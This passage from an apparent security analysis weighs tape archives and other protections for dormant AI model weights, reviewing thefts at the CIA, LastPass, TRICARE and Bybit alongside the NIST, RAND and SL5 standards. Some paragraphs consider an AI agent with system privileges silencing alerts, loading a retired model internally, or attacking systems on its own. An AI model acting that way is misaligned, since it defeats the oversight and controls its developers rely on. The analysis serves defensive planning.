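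Tape also limits how fast a skilled outsider can work. Kutscher reports that the median time for one criminal group to hand a compromised network to another fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Schwartau, writing on network security, suggests assuming that protective measures do not delay an attacker. A tape drive's top speed is an exception, because a stolen password cannot make the drive read faster. A slow network cable would similarly limit how fast an attacker could copy data from a disk.

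An outsider who gets administrator rights is much harder to stop. If those rights let the outsider silence the alert, the chance of detection falls to zero, and the formula then gives a zero chance of interruption however slow the tape is. The storage administrator therefore must not control the alerts, approvals or keys.

Much of the delay may give no protection against an employee with legitimate access. According to Duggan and Scharmer, analysts who model insiders at nuclear sites assign no detection or delay to the places the insider normally enters. A researcher authorized to recall models can make a plausible request, wait 83 minutes and receive the weights, because reviewers have plenty of time to investigate the request but no reason to do so.

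Protection then depends on the second approver. Duggan and Scharmer recommend that both people take part in the work, with separate keys and different responsibilities, and check each other's actions. For weights, the second person could stay with the staged copy until it is deleted, rather than only approving the request. This would also reveal an employee who recalled a model for an approved experiment and then used it for something else. The log and the possibility of being questioned may deter such misuse, much as the delay deters pharmacy robbers.

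An insider can also help others by weakening the defences. Ozkutuk and Chirayath simulated 100,000 attacks on an imaginary nuclear institute for each combination of strategy and insider help. Guards interrupted 83% of attackers who knew the weakest path. That share fell to 81% when an insider removed detection along the path, 77% when the insider removed delay, and 73% with both removed. The declines were modest because the institute had many layers of protection. A tape archive with one alert and one delay could lose all its protection if an administrator switched off the alert.

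A state intelligence service can avoid both the alert and the delay by waiting for a legitimate recall and reading the staged copy. Given the 122-day median for espionage, its chance of success is about three in four if it can reach the machine that receives the weights. Thiergart and colleagues plan for operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, and such an operation could easily wait for the next quarterly recall. If the weights were recalled to an isolated machine, the service would have to recruit an employee or break into the building. It would gain less from running the model on the developer's machines than from stealing the weights, because it could lose access to those machines at any time.

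An AI agent with system privileges can act much faster than the reviewers, but it can't speed up a tape drive. If the agent has no control over approvals, alerts or keys, people have the same 83 minutes to stop it as they would a human intruder. If it also administers the alerts, they may never learn that a recall has started. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues has no measures specific to misaligned models yet.

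Unauthorised use is a particular concern with an agent, because it might run a retired model inside the company without sending any weights out. A limit on outbound data wouldn't stop this. The only delay would be the recall from tape, and keeping the staged copy only briefly doesn't help if the agent can load the model as soon as it arrives.

AI agents could also make recalls more common. If a developer lets them retrieve old models for routine experiments, requests might rise from four a year to forty a day, too many for the reviewer to phone someone about each one. To keep that check, the developer would have to bar agents from requesting recalls or have a named employee submit and explain every request for them.

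## Thefts and losses from backups, tapes and cold storage

There appears to be no public record of anyone stealing model weights from a tape archive, but thieves have taken other things from backups and cold storage. Four such thefts are described in court records, official findings or statements from the victims. A CIA employee copied the agency's hacking tools from backups in 2016, and an intruder copied LastPass's customer database from a cloud backup in 2022. In 2011, a thief stole tapes of US military health records from a parked car. In 2025, hackers took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from an offline wallet during a transfer that the owner's staff had approved.

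### Backups within reach of a command

Joshua Schulte, who stole the CIA's tools, was a software developer in the unit that built them. He also administered one of the unit's servers for a time, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*. In April 2016, after moving to another branch, he gave himself administrator rights over a project he no longer worked on. The CIA noticed, warned him and ordered that developers' administrator rights be transferred to another division.

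That response missed a session Schulte had secretly opened before he lost his rights. On 20 April, after the other developers had left the office, he used that session to restore his rights, break into the backups and copy the unit's entire archive of tools. He then returned the network to its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log files. WikiLeaks began publishing the material 321 days later under the name Vault 7.

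The backups gave Schulte everything at once, including work he was no longer supposed to see. A shared backup of all a developer's retired models would give a thief every one of them at once. The open session matters too, because a developer that revokes someone's right to recall weights also has to close that person's sessions and cancel any pending recalls.

The CIA's system kept logs, but an administrator could delete them. Prosecutors still reconstructed the evening in enough detail for a jury to convict Schulte in 2022, far too late to protect the files. An 83-minute recall probably wouldn't have stopped him either, since he was working in an empty office. A rule requiring a colleague's consent would have been harder to get around, provided he couldn't forge that consent from his session.

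LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, had taken more care over access to its backups. According to the *Penalty Notice* (2025) from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, LastPass kept the backups in Amazon's cloud storage, and downloading them required an access key and an encryption key. The company stored the encryption key with its source code, in encrypted form. A third key decrypted it, and four senior engineers had that key in their work password vaults.

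The theft took two break-ins, possibly by different attackers. In the first, an intruder used a software developer's laptop to copy source code, which included the encryption key, itself encrypted. An automatic alert revealed the break-in on 11 August 2022, and LastPass began a formal investigation the next day. Between 16 and 18 August it replaced its Amazon access keys. LastPass believed the encryption key was still safe because the key needed to decrypt it was stored elsewhere.

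By then an attacker had also compromised the home computer of one of the four engineers. The engineer used the same master password to open a personal vault and a work vault on that computer. On 20 August, two days after LastPass finished replacing the access keys, the attacker exported the contents of the work vault, which included the access key and the key needed to decrypt the encryption key.

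LastPass had separated its keys, but one engineer's vault contained two of them. Two-person approval for weights could fail in the same way if one employee's saved passwords include a colleague's approval credentials, or if a single administrator can reset both people's accounts. The ICO fined LastPass about £1.2 million for letting staff open work vaults on personal devices and link those vaults to personal accounts.

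The dates matter most for judging what a slow retrieval could have done:

| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 August | Copying of the backup data begins |
| 22 September | Copying ends |
| 15 October | First automatic alert about this intrusion |
| 2 November | LastPass's security team learns of the alert |
| 15 December | Amazon confirms that the attacker took a copy of the database |

The first alert came 23 days after the copying had ended. It went to a mailing list made up almost entirely of staff from LastPass's sister company, and for 18 days nobody was sure who should investigate. The security team heard about the copying 75 days after it began. Even Amazon's slowest archive tier, which can take 48 hours to retrieve data, would have delivered the data more than two months before that.

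Amazon's logs recorded the copying, but no prompt alert reached anyone who would check it. LastPass made backups routinely but presumably had little reason to download one, so an alert for every download might have produced few false alarms. Alerts for retrieving dormant weights have the same advantage.

OIPC Alberta's *P2023-ND-014* (2023), a decision by the Canadian province's privacy regulator, quotes a narrower account from LastPass, in which the attacker copied five pieces of the database between 8 and 22 September. The oldest dated from 20 August and the newest from 16 September, so the attacker was taking backups that hadn't existed at the time of the break-in. Similarly, if a developer automatically sends new checkpoints to an archive, a thief with lasting access would get each one as it arrived.

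The ICO found no evidence that the attacker had read customers' saved passwords, which were encrypted with keys derived from master passwords that LastPass never had. The attacker did get names, email addresses, billing addresses and the addresses of websites in the vaults. Anyone with the stolen copy can also keep guessing weak master passwords indefinitely. An AI developer needs access to its own models, so it couldn't rely on keys it never holds, but it could use long random keys that nobody can guess and keep them separate from the storage system.

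### Tapes outside the library

In September 2011, someone smashed the window of a car in a San Antonio parking garage and took a GPS unit, a stereo and several data tapes containing military health records. The car belonged to an employee of SAIC, a contractor that handled data for TRICARE, the US military's health programme. No computer system was protecting the tapes at the time. *In re* (Boasberg, 2014), a federal judge's opinion on the lawsuits that followed, puts the number of patients at 4.7 million.

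Nextgov's *SAIC* (2011) reports that the employee was driving the tapes from one federal facility to another, and puts the number of patients at 4.9 million. According to the police report, the theft happened between 7:53 a.m. and about 4 p.m., so the tapes may have been unattended in the car for most of a working day. A retrieval log would have recorded the employee correctly and raised no suspicion, because moving the tapes was part of the job.

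Encryption would have made the loss far less serious. SAIC said some of the personal information was encrypted, but not to the federal standard. The operating system that the government facility used for the backup couldn't meet that standard, according to Nextgov's *Stolen TRICARE health records did not meet federal encryption standards* (2011). A developer that promises to keep models for decades could end up in a similar position if its oldest tapes still have the encryption available when it wrote them.

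Nobody knows whether the thief read the tapes. According to Boasberg, the thief would have had to recognise them as data tapes, find a tape reader and the right software, decrypt some of the contents and make sense of TRICARE's database. The police never caught the thief, and Boasberg thought the tapes "could be lying in a landfill somewhere in Texas". He dismissed most of the 33 plaintiffs because they couldn't show that anyone had seen or misused their data. He let two continue, but at that stage a judge has to treat plaintiffs' factual claims as true, so his ruling doesn't establish that anyone read the tapes.

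Those obstacles protect against an opportunistic thief, such as one who breaks into a car for its stereo. Someone who steals a cartridge for the weights will know what it is and can buy a drive. The thief can then read it at home without making a recall request that would trigger an alert or that a reviewer could cancel. Unless the developer has encrypted the weights and kept the key elsewhere, the speed of the drive is the only part of the proposed design that slows this thief down.

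Tapes sometimes have to travel, for example when a developer wants copies at a second site in case of fire. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that in May 2025 OpenAI brought the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, in locked metal briefcases with armed security. The weights were for Venado, a supercomputer with no connection to the wider internet. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed that August that o3 was running on Venado, which was on a classified network. The details of the delivery come from a journalist, and neither OpenAI nor the laboratory appears to have published an account of it.

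Guards and locked cases protect weights in transit, which is the stage that went wrong in San Antonio. But the delivery left another copy of the weights at a site where OpenAI had to rely on someone else's security. A nuclear weapons laboratory is probably among the safer places to leave a copy, but most customers who want a model on their own machines don't have comparable guards.

Los Alamos also has something close to the proposed safeguard. The laboratory showed a Vox reporter a robotic tape library containing nuclear data too sensitive for an accessible network. "The world's nuclear information is right in there," said Gary Grider, its director for high-performance computing. The library is a good sign that robotic tape can be part of a very secure system, but it is weak evidence of how much security the tape itself adds, because the library is inside a guarded laboratory whose computers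 are cut off from the internet. The laboratory may have chosen tape largely for its low cost and large capacity.

### When approvers see the wrong request

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, had both protections that the CIA's backups seem to have lacked. It kept much of its customers' money in cold wallets, whose spending keys are stored offline. The cold wallet the hackers attacked also required several people to sign each transfer. Bybit periodically moved money from that wallet to a hot wallet, which is online and covers everyday withdrawals.

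On 21 February 2025, hackers took over one of these scheduled transfers. Bybit (2025) said the hackers had altered the program controlling the wallet and disguised the change on the screen where staff signed. The hackers stole more than 400,000 units of the currency ether and a related token. Senior staff had approved every transfer to the hackers, according to S&P Global's *Bybit Hack Underlines Importance of Cyber Resilience* (2025). The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to the North Korean government.

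Bybit later said the hackers had compromised the credentials of a developer at Safe, which provided the wallet software, and used Safe's systems to deceive the signers. Two outside forensic firms found no sign of a break-in at Bybit itself.

Two-person approval for weights has the same weakness. The approvers might see a request to send an old model to an isolated test machine while the software prepares to send an unreleased model to an ordinary server. A third approver wouldn't help if all three looked at the same false screen. A developer could show each request on a separate device that the recall software can't alter, and have the archive refuse any recall that differs from what the approvers signed. The developer would also have to check that device's suppliers, since Bybit's own systems were apparently sound.

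The hackers chose a moment when Bybit was expecting money to leave the wallet. An intruder who waits for a legitimate recall would have similar cover, because staff would already expect the weights to appear on disk.

Bybit is also the only one of the four cases in which a delay might have helped. The company noticed the unauthorised activity on the day of the transfer, at about 12:30 p.m. UTC, but couldn't reverse the transfer. If the system had held the signed transfer for a few hours, someone could have used different software to examine the real instruction. Without that check, a delay would only have postponed the theft, because Bybit presumably noticed the hack only when the money left. An owner whose weights were copied wouldn't have that warning, because the originals would still be in place.

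Bybit, which had more than $20 billion in assets, reported that its other cold wallets were safe. Keeping the money in separate wallets prevented a far larger loss. A developer could limit losses in the same way by giving each dormant model its own encryption key and requiring separate approval for each.

The attackers in these older cases were people, as far as anyone knows. The intrusion at Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 showed that an AI agent can attack a company's working systems by itself. It didn't involve a tape library or stored backups, so it isn't evidence of how well either would resist such an attack. But approval screens, administrator sessions and logs are software, and a developer now has to expect AI attackers to test them at any hour.

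### What slow retrieval would have changed

The four thefts give a rough idea of which parts of the proposal would have made a difference.

| Theft | An 83-minute wait alone | A check by someone outside the storage team |
|---|---|---|
| CIA tools | Probably no effect, as Schulte had the office to himself | Could have stopped him if his session couldn't forge the approval |
| LastPass backups | No effect, as the security team heard 75 days after copying began | Would probably have stopped the download, as no colleague had asked for it |
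| Military health tapes | No effect, as the tapes had left the building | Little effect, as the trip was legitimate, unless the checker insisted on a guard |
| Bybit's cold wallet | Might have helped if someone had examined the real instruction | Several people did approve it, but they saw a false description |

The wait alone would probably not have stopped any of the four thefts. An independent check looks more useful, and the Bybit case shows what such a check needs to work. These are guesses, and they assume the thieves would not have changed their plans. Schulte knew his unit's systems well and might have copied the working files instead if the backups had been harder to reach.

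### Leaked models and distilled models

The best-known leaks of model weights came from copies that developers had shared with outsiders. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Keeping the developers' own copies on tape would not have prevented either leak.

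No developer appears to have confirmed a theft of frontier weights in 2025 or 2026. The group that used Anthropic's Mythos without authorisation accessed a running model, so it didn't need a copy of the weights.

Distillation is another loss that storage can't prevent. The NSA, CISA and FBI warned about it in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, then used the answers to train their own models.

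The companies reached the models through ordinary services, sending some requests directly to the developers and others through cloud providers or resellers that hide who the customer is. The agencies also described shared premium subscriptions and a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations".

The agencies' three main recommendations concern the live service rather than storage. The agencies advised developers to look for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, to subtly alter answers when they suspect distillation, and to share information with other companies. Sharing information is meant to expose campaigns that spread their requests over many providers, since each provider sees only part of the traffic.

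In one example, the agencies say Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, partly on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If so, some of Claude Fable 5's abilities may already be available in a public model without anyone having taken Claude's weights. It is harder to establish how much of Kimi K3's ability came from Claude, because a distilled model's abilities also come from other data and its developer's training methods.

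Outsiders can distil a model only while it is answering questions, so they can't distil one that was never released or get any more from a retired one once its last service has closed. Access to the weights is therefore still the main thing to protect for an unreleased model. If a model served millions of customers before going to tape, competitors may already have collected much of what they wanted.

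Distillation might also reduce the temptation to steal weights, since a company could learn from a rival's answers without risking a break-in. But a thief who wants the exact model with its safeguards removed can't get it through a service that refuses dangerous requests, so a state looking for a hacking tool would probably still prefer the weights.

### Why surviving ransomware is weaker evidence

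The best-established benefit of keeping copies offline is that they survive attacks that destroy data. In 2017 the NotPetya malware wiped computers across the shipping company Maersk. A server in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline, and Maersk used its data to rebuild the network. Companies now deliberately disconnect backups to protect them from such attacks.

Experience with ransomware applies only partly to theft, because ransomware has to change or delete data, while a thief only has to read it. A write-once cartridge in a robotic library can survive ransomware, but the robot will still load it for anyone with the right credentials. Ejecting the cartridge from the library protects against both kinds of attack.

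Extra copies of a model reduce the risk of losing it but increase the risk of theft. Suppose a developer has three copies, and an attacker has an independent 10% chance of reaching each. The attacker has a 0.1% chance (0.1³) of reaching all three and so destroying the model, but about a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of reaching at least one, which is enough to steal it. In practice the chances are rarely independent, because one administrator's password may open all three. This makes destruction more likely than calculated and theft somewhat less likely.

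Owners also discover theft and loss in very different ways. A company hit by ransomware knows almost immediately because its files stop working and somebody demands money. The CIA and LastPass still had their data after the thefts, so their backups had prevented loss. A developer that restores its models after every ransomware drill has learned very little about whether someone could copy them.

### Thefts missing from the record

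Records of known thefts leave out failed attempts and thefts that nobody noticed. If a reviewer phones a researcher, learns that a request is false and cancels the recall, the company has little reason to announce it. Known cases therefore make protective measures look worse than they are.

Suppose thieves attack 100 archives and fail at 90, and eight of the ten victims never notice the theft. The public would hear of two thefts and none of the 90 successful defences. The actual numbers are unknown, so although the four cases can show how protections fail, we can't use them to estimate how often.

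The record also omits undetected thefts, which makes owners look better at discovering losses than they are. WikiLeaks published the CIA's tools, the SAIC employee's car had a broken window, and Bybit's money was gone. LastPass needed information from Amazon before it could confirm what the attacker had taken. A state that copied a model and ran it quietly might leave none of these clues. If Schulte had given the tools to a government that kept them secret, the CIA might have taken much longer to discover the theft.

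Disclosure rules written to protect patients and customers wouldn't normally cover the theft of a model. The US health department requires health organisations to report breaches that affect more than 500 people, and the ICO investigated the LastPass theft because it exposed personal data. Developers may also keep quiet about a stolen model to avoid alarming investors or helping other thieves.

The apparent absence of thefts through a tape library's robot is therefore hard to interpret. Robotic libraries may be difficult to rob, thieves may find easier copies elsewhere, or victims may not have noticed the thefts. A developer could learn more by hiring a team to try to steal a harmless file the size of a model, without warning the people who review recalls. Publishing both failed and successful attempts would start to fill the gap in the record.

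## What security standards and AI companies require for stored weights

Security standards for stored weights show which protections experienced specialists consider prudent, and whether those include a slow or offline medium. The standards don't report trials in which a control stopped a thief, and experts disagreed about several of the strictest requirements.

### NIST's offline storage control

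The control closest to the tape proposal is SC-28(2), Offline Storage, in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue that many US security rules build on. An organisation that adopts this control must take the information it selects out of online storage and store it "offline in a secure location". According to NIST, this "eliminates the possibility" of unauthorised access to the information through a network.

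That claim is true of a cartridge on a shelf but not of one in a robotic library, which is nearline rather than offline. It also stops being true once a recall copies the weights to disk. A developer that uses automated retrieval, as the proposal specifies, therefore doesn't get the benefit NIST describes.

NIST says organisations may move information offline "in lieu of" protecting it online. The parent control, SC-28, suggests this when they can't adequately protect stored data by other means. SC-28 focuses on data being at rest, rather than on the type of storage device or how often people use it, and the usual protection for such data is encryption.

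NIST groups its controls into baselines, which are starting sets for systems of low, moderate and high impact. The *SC-28* page on the reference site csf.tools lists encryption of stored data in the moderate and high baselines but offline storage in none. This omission is weak evidence against offline storage, since baselines have to suit ordinary government systems whose users need their data every day. No baseline includes protected storage for cryptographic keys either, yet the SL5 Standard requires it for AI chips.

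The Secure Controls Framework's *Offline Storage*, from a catalogue of more than 1,500 controls, fits dormant weights better. Under this control, an organisation should archive unused data offline until its retention rules allow disposal. A company that has promised to keep its models indefinitely would never reach the disposal step.

NIST has no finished guidance specific to model weights. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* describes a NIST project to adapt the SP 800-53 catalogue to AI. NIST renamed the project in October 2026 after an executive order told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The project is meant to cover weights, but its controls for AI developers are still a proposal. The outline NIST released in January 2026 concerns predictive AI.

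### The 2026 draft on storage security

Chandramouli and Hibbard give much more detail in their July 2026 draft for NIST, though it covers storage in general. They distinguish copies for ordinary mishaps, such as a failed disk, from copies for recovering after a cyberattack. The second kind needs its own storage and its own management system, on an isolated network that nobody can enter with everyday credentials.

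The draft's rules would let only one person, or a very small group of executives or security managers, reach these copies. An even smaller group could grant access to others. A storage administrator's stolen password would then be useless, which would close the largest gap in the tape design. But the draft allows access by a single person, who could copy a model alone. A developer worried about theft would have to add two-person approval.

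Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend considering an air gap, meaning full physical and network separation, around sensitive recovery copies. They also describe a weaker version that keeps the data ports shut except during scheduled transfers. A developer could apply this to a tape library by connecting it only after approving a recall. For most of the year, an intruder couldn't reach the library without also controlling the switch that connects it.

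The draft advises sending recovery copies to an isolated staging environment first, which would also suit a staged copy of the weights. The draft also calls for checking the isolation at least once a year, and quarterly for sensitive systems, because settings change over time.

These measures are mainly meant to help an organisation recover after an attacker has damaged its data, so some of them make theft easier. For example, keeping copies at another site, as advised, gives a thief a second location to target. However, the draft also advises removing obsolete replicas and snapshots, which leaves fewer copies to steal.

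Chandramouli and Hibbard treat physical theft separately, warning that thieves can take media "whether online or offline", from its usual place or in transit, and that some know which cartridge they want. They recommend an inventory that records each item's location, owner, contents and encryption, along with what to do if it disappears. For sensitive removable media, they suggest considering radio tags, satellite tracking and tamper protection. They also raise the possibility of media that destroys itself on command, but caution that an attacker could trigger it. Destruction could be worse than theft for a company that had promised to preserve its models.

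A related control in the NIST catalogue, reproduced by Open Security Architecture, restricts entry to media storage areas and logs attempts to get in. This would cover cartridges on a shelf, which the library software can't monitor.

### RAND's levels

Discussions of weight security usually use terms from RAND's 2024 report. It defines five security levels, each describing the protection that experts thought a developer would need against a given class of attacker. RAND cautions that the levels are for rough calibration and aren't a standard.

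**Level 3** is meant to protect against insiders and capable criminal groups. The developer keeps weights in a few centrally managed places, and researchers can't make their own copies. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each copy of the full weights. No more than 20 people are able to copy them. Recalling the weights from tape creates a new full copy on disk, so each recall would presumably need the same approval.

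Security staff must also review sensitive actions before they run. RAND notes that this "may introduce a significant delay", which it treats as a drawback of the review, whereas in the tape proposal the delay itself is supposed to protect the weights.

RAND also suggests decoys at level 3, such as a fake copy of the weights that triggers an alert when somebody opens it. This would suit a tape archive well, because the developer could add a stub for a model that never existed, and any attempt to recall it would be suspicious. However, many of the experts RAND consulted thought decoys were ineffective, and an insider would probably know which models were real.

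**Level 4** is for the routine operations of leading state hackers. RAND enforces a wait at this level, but it applies to changes in the software through which people use the weights. A change can take effect no sooner than 24 hours after someone proposes it. Otherwise an attacker who had taken over several employees' computers could propose and approve malicious code overnight. A 24-hour hold on approved recalls would similarly give colleagues time to notice a forged request. That hold is about 17 times as long as the 83-minute recall of a 2 TB model.

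Level 4 also requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave, for example a low-capacity cable. The logs must go where nobody can edit them, such as a separate network reached through a one-way link.

**Level 5** is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and RAND said in 2024 that no developer could yet achieve it. It requires the weights to be kept either on a completely isolated network or inside specialised versions of a hardware security module. An ordinary module protects a small cryptographic key, whereas RAND's version would contain the whole model and could run or fine-tune it, but could never output the weights.

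An isolated network doesn't count as offline storage under NIST's control, because people and machines on it can read the weights immediately. A robotic tape library on that network would be nearline storage for them. Outside intruders couldn't reach the library because the network is isolated, which would protect weights stored on any medium.

RAND's experts agreed less about the higher security levels. Some thought level 3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a priority operation by a top state. They also disagreed strongly about limits on outbound data, which some considered extremely useful and others considered both ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work.

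### Outbound limits

The table compares RAND's examples of outbound limits with a tape drive. It assumes a 2 TB model and a thief who has one route out and may have compressed the weights first.

| Limit | Uncompressed | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 KB per hour (example for level 3) | 571 years | 36 years | 6 years |
| 5% of the weights per year (example for level 4) | 20 years | 15 months | 10 weeks |
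| 50 GB per month (level 5, isolated network) | 40 months | 11 weeks | 12 days |
| One tape drive at 400 MB/s | 83 minutes | 83 minutes | 83 minutes |

A developer at level 5 must meet the level 4 limit on network connections as well as a 50 GB monthly cap on everything that leaves, including drives and paper documents. Level 5 looks laxer than level 4 because RAND set this cap as a fixed amount, which is generous for a 2 TB model.

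RAND anticipated that thieves would compress the weights, so it advised developers to assume that a thief needs at most a tenth of the model's full size, and preferably much less. If a developer calculated the 5% from a tenth of the size, a thief with 16-fold compression would need 12.5 years.

These delays are long enough to work without an alarm. If public models will overtake a retired model before a thief finishes stealing it, detecting the theft hardly matters. No tape drive is slow enough to delay a thief that long. A variant without safeguards may stay dangerous for much longer, so it needs a tighter limit.

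A limit on outbound data is also much less disruptive for dormant weights. A live model has to send answers to millions of people, and every answer counts toward the limit. An archive of retired models has almost nothing to send, so a developer could recall a model onto machines with an extremely tight limit and inconvenience only the few researchers who need it.

An outbound limit can't stop someone from running a model inside the protected system, and it doesn't apply to a cartridge that an employee carries out of the building.

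### The SL5 Standard

Thiergart and colleagues turned RAND's fifth level into draft requirements in March 2026. A developer's most sensitive work must be on a network with no outside connections. The machines that read the weights directly must be in separate "weight enclaves" within that network, each in a single building. The enclaves can run only tested and signed code, so a researcher can't start an improvised session and copy files.

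Sensitive operations need two authorised people, at least one of them from the group with the highest level of vetting. The draft recommends enforcing this with cryptography or an approval system, and NIST's guidance on this control suggests rotating the duty to make collusion less likely. Two authorised people must also be present in the physically protected areas at all times, so if a developer kept its tape library there, an employee could not take a cartridge unobserved.

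Thiergart and colleagues rely on a hardware cap on outbound data to prevent theft "even if attempts go undetected". They don't specify the cap because it depends on the size of the model and on the attacker. They assume that the weights are much larger than any data that legitimately has to leave. If models shrink or outputs grow until that is no longer true, the developer needs a different defence.

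Version 0.1 of the draft covers only measures that developers must begin years ahead, such as buildings and chips, so the absence of NIST's offline storage control isn't a rejection. A company can presumably buy a tape library and a safe much faster. A later version is supposed to add the remaining measures.

### The dispute over removable media

RAND and the SL5 Standard seem to disagree about whether a portable device may ever contain a full model.

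RAND's rule for an isolated network allows data to leave only on encrypted devices that are easy to destroy and have at most a hundredth of the capacity needed for the weights, or 20 GB for a 2 TB model. Transfers should be rare, and several people must review each one. Even if every reviewer makes a mistake, the size limit prevents anyone from carrying out the whole model on one device, unless it has been compressed to a hundredth of its size.

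A 40 TB tape cartridge has 2,000 times that capacity. Cartridges comply with RAND's rule if they never leave the isolated network, but a tape archive fills the protected room with them, and a thief could carry out a developer's entire collection of retired models on just one.

Thiergart and colleagues, by contrast, require physical media for some large transfers. Their enclaves can't connect to each other directly, and the cap on outbound data is too low to send a full model. A developer that wants the same model in two buildings therefore has to carry it between them on encrypted media with physical safeguards. Tape would be an obvious choice.

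RAND's rule covers data leaving the protected system for the outside world, while the rule from Thiergart and colleagues covers weights moving between two protected places. RAND makes one exception, for weights that leave inside a device, such as a hardware security module, that never reveals them. An ordinary encrypted cartridge doesn't qualify, because anyone with the key can read it.

The disagreement matters while the cartridge is in transit. Thiergart and colleagues trust encryption and guards at that point, whereas RAND would prefer that no such cartridge existed. A developer could address most of both concerns by creating the decryption key at the destination and never sending it with the tape. For dormant weights, it is easier to avoid transport by archiving each model in the enclave where staff last used it. The developer would then have to accept the risk of losing the archive in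 a fire, or make a second copy and guard it in transit.

### Keys that nobody can recover

Level 5 includes what RAND calls an "irrecoverable key policy", which bars alternative access and systems for retrieving keys. This is probably because an attacker who can't break the encryption could use any system for recovering lost keys to steal them.

A company that loses the key to a live model's weights might reload them from another protected copy. But if every copy of a retired model depends on one key, losing that key would mean losing the model, which a company that has promised to preserve its models can't easily accept.

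Splitting the key helps with both problems. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method in 1979 that divides a secret among several people so that only a chosen number of them can rebuild it. For a rule of three out of five, the developer picks a random curve of the form f(x) = s + ax + bx², where s is the key. Each of five custodians gets one point on the curve. Any three points determine the curve and therefore s. Two points fit some curve for every possible value of s, so two dishonest custodians learn nothing about the key. (The real method uses whole-number arithmetic with a prime modulus, which makes this exact.)

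Suppose each custodian has a 10% chance of losing their share over the life of the archive, and a thief has a 10% chance of getting each share.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing the key | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 10% | 10% |
| Three full copies of the key | 0.1% | 27% |
| Five shares, any three of which rebuild the key | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The percentages assume that losses and thefts are independent. Unlike extra copies of the key, shares reduce the risk of both loss and theft. If a custodian leaves, any three of the remaining four can rebuild the key and issue new shares, so replacing them requires no special recovery route.

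The shares don't let anyone bypass the approval rule, because rebuilding the key always takes three people. A very strict reading of RAND's policy might still rule them out. If three shares disappear, the key can't be rebuilt and the model is lost, so the developer should check every year that the custodians still have them.

### Laws and company statements

Governments have so far asked developers to protect weights without telling them to take any offline.

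The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to a list of storage rules. Developers can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its recommended measures include a register of every device and location where weights are stored, strong encryption in storage and in transit, and computing that protects the weights during use. Protection must continue until the developer publishes or securely deletes the weights, even if the model has been retired. The Code exempts any model less capable than one anyone can download, so many retired models would become exempt within a year or two.

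A register of copies would probably protect dormant weights better than a tape library, because it could reveal forgotten copies on old serving machines.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, takes a lighter approach. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer, but it lets them choose the measures. A developer could list a tape archive among those measures, but the law gives it no particular reason to build one.

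The companies have mostly described limits on outbound traffic, approvals for access, and encryption. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said that it required two people to authorise access to weights and had begun to limit outbound traffic from the systems that contain them. It noted that the size of the weights helps defenders, which is also the reasoning in the SL5 Standard. OpenAI argued in 2024 for chips that would keep weights encrypted until they reached an authorised processor. It also wanted AI systems to be able to work offline, a form of network isolation, but that proposal doesn't cover archives. Google's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels, based on RAND's, for models that reach dangerous capabilities.

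None of these laws or company statements calls for storing dormant weights offline. But the companies' silence is weak evidence about what they do. At level 4, RAND advises developers to treat important details of their weight security as sensitive, so a company that stores weights offline might choose not to disclose it.

### What the slow medium adds to each alternative

The standards mostly rely on three protections that work on any medium: limits on outbound data, control of the decryption key, and computing that keeps the weights encrypted. A developer has to compare the tape proposal with these because it has limited money and staff time for security.

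Limits on outbound data already delay theft by months or years, so the 83 minutes that tape adds makes little difference. Tape may even weaken this defence, because a cartridge can be carried out without using the network. The slow drive helps only against someone who wants to run a retired model in place, since outbound limits don't stop an attack that sends no data out. A software hold could delay that person for longer.

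**A split key with an enforced wait** works like a time-delay safe. The developer encrypts each dormant model, and a hardware security module releases the key only after two approvals and a fixed delay of, say, 24 hours. Until then, every copy is unreadable, including one on a stolen cartridge or a forgotten disk. The delay from a tape drive, by contrast, no longer applies once a cartridge has left the building.

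If the custodians can combine their key shares on a laptop, they can bypass the module and its 24-hour wait. One share needed to rebuild the key should therefore stay inside a module that enforces the delay with its own clock, with a duplicate module elsewhere in case the first fails. The storage administrator must not be able to change that clock. Once the module releases the key, however, the weights are as exposed as after any other recall.

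Tape offers no protection while a model is running. Confidential computing covers this last stage. The processor decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read, and it releases the model's answers but not the weights. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next step to take.

The technology still has gaps. Thiergart and colleagues note that the memory protection in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on the computer's main processor, and that chip makers don't promise protection against physical attacks. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations to extract data that none of them would reveal alone.

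Confidential computing is also hard to combine with long-term storage. RAND recommends creating the key inside the chip's protected area and never letting it out. An archive encrypted that way would become unreadable if the chip failed, which could easily happen within twenty years. A developer would need to encrypt the archived copy under a separate split key and pass the weights to a protected chip at each recall.

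| Alternative | What it leaves unprotected | What a tape library adds | What an offline cartridge adds |
|---|---|---|---|
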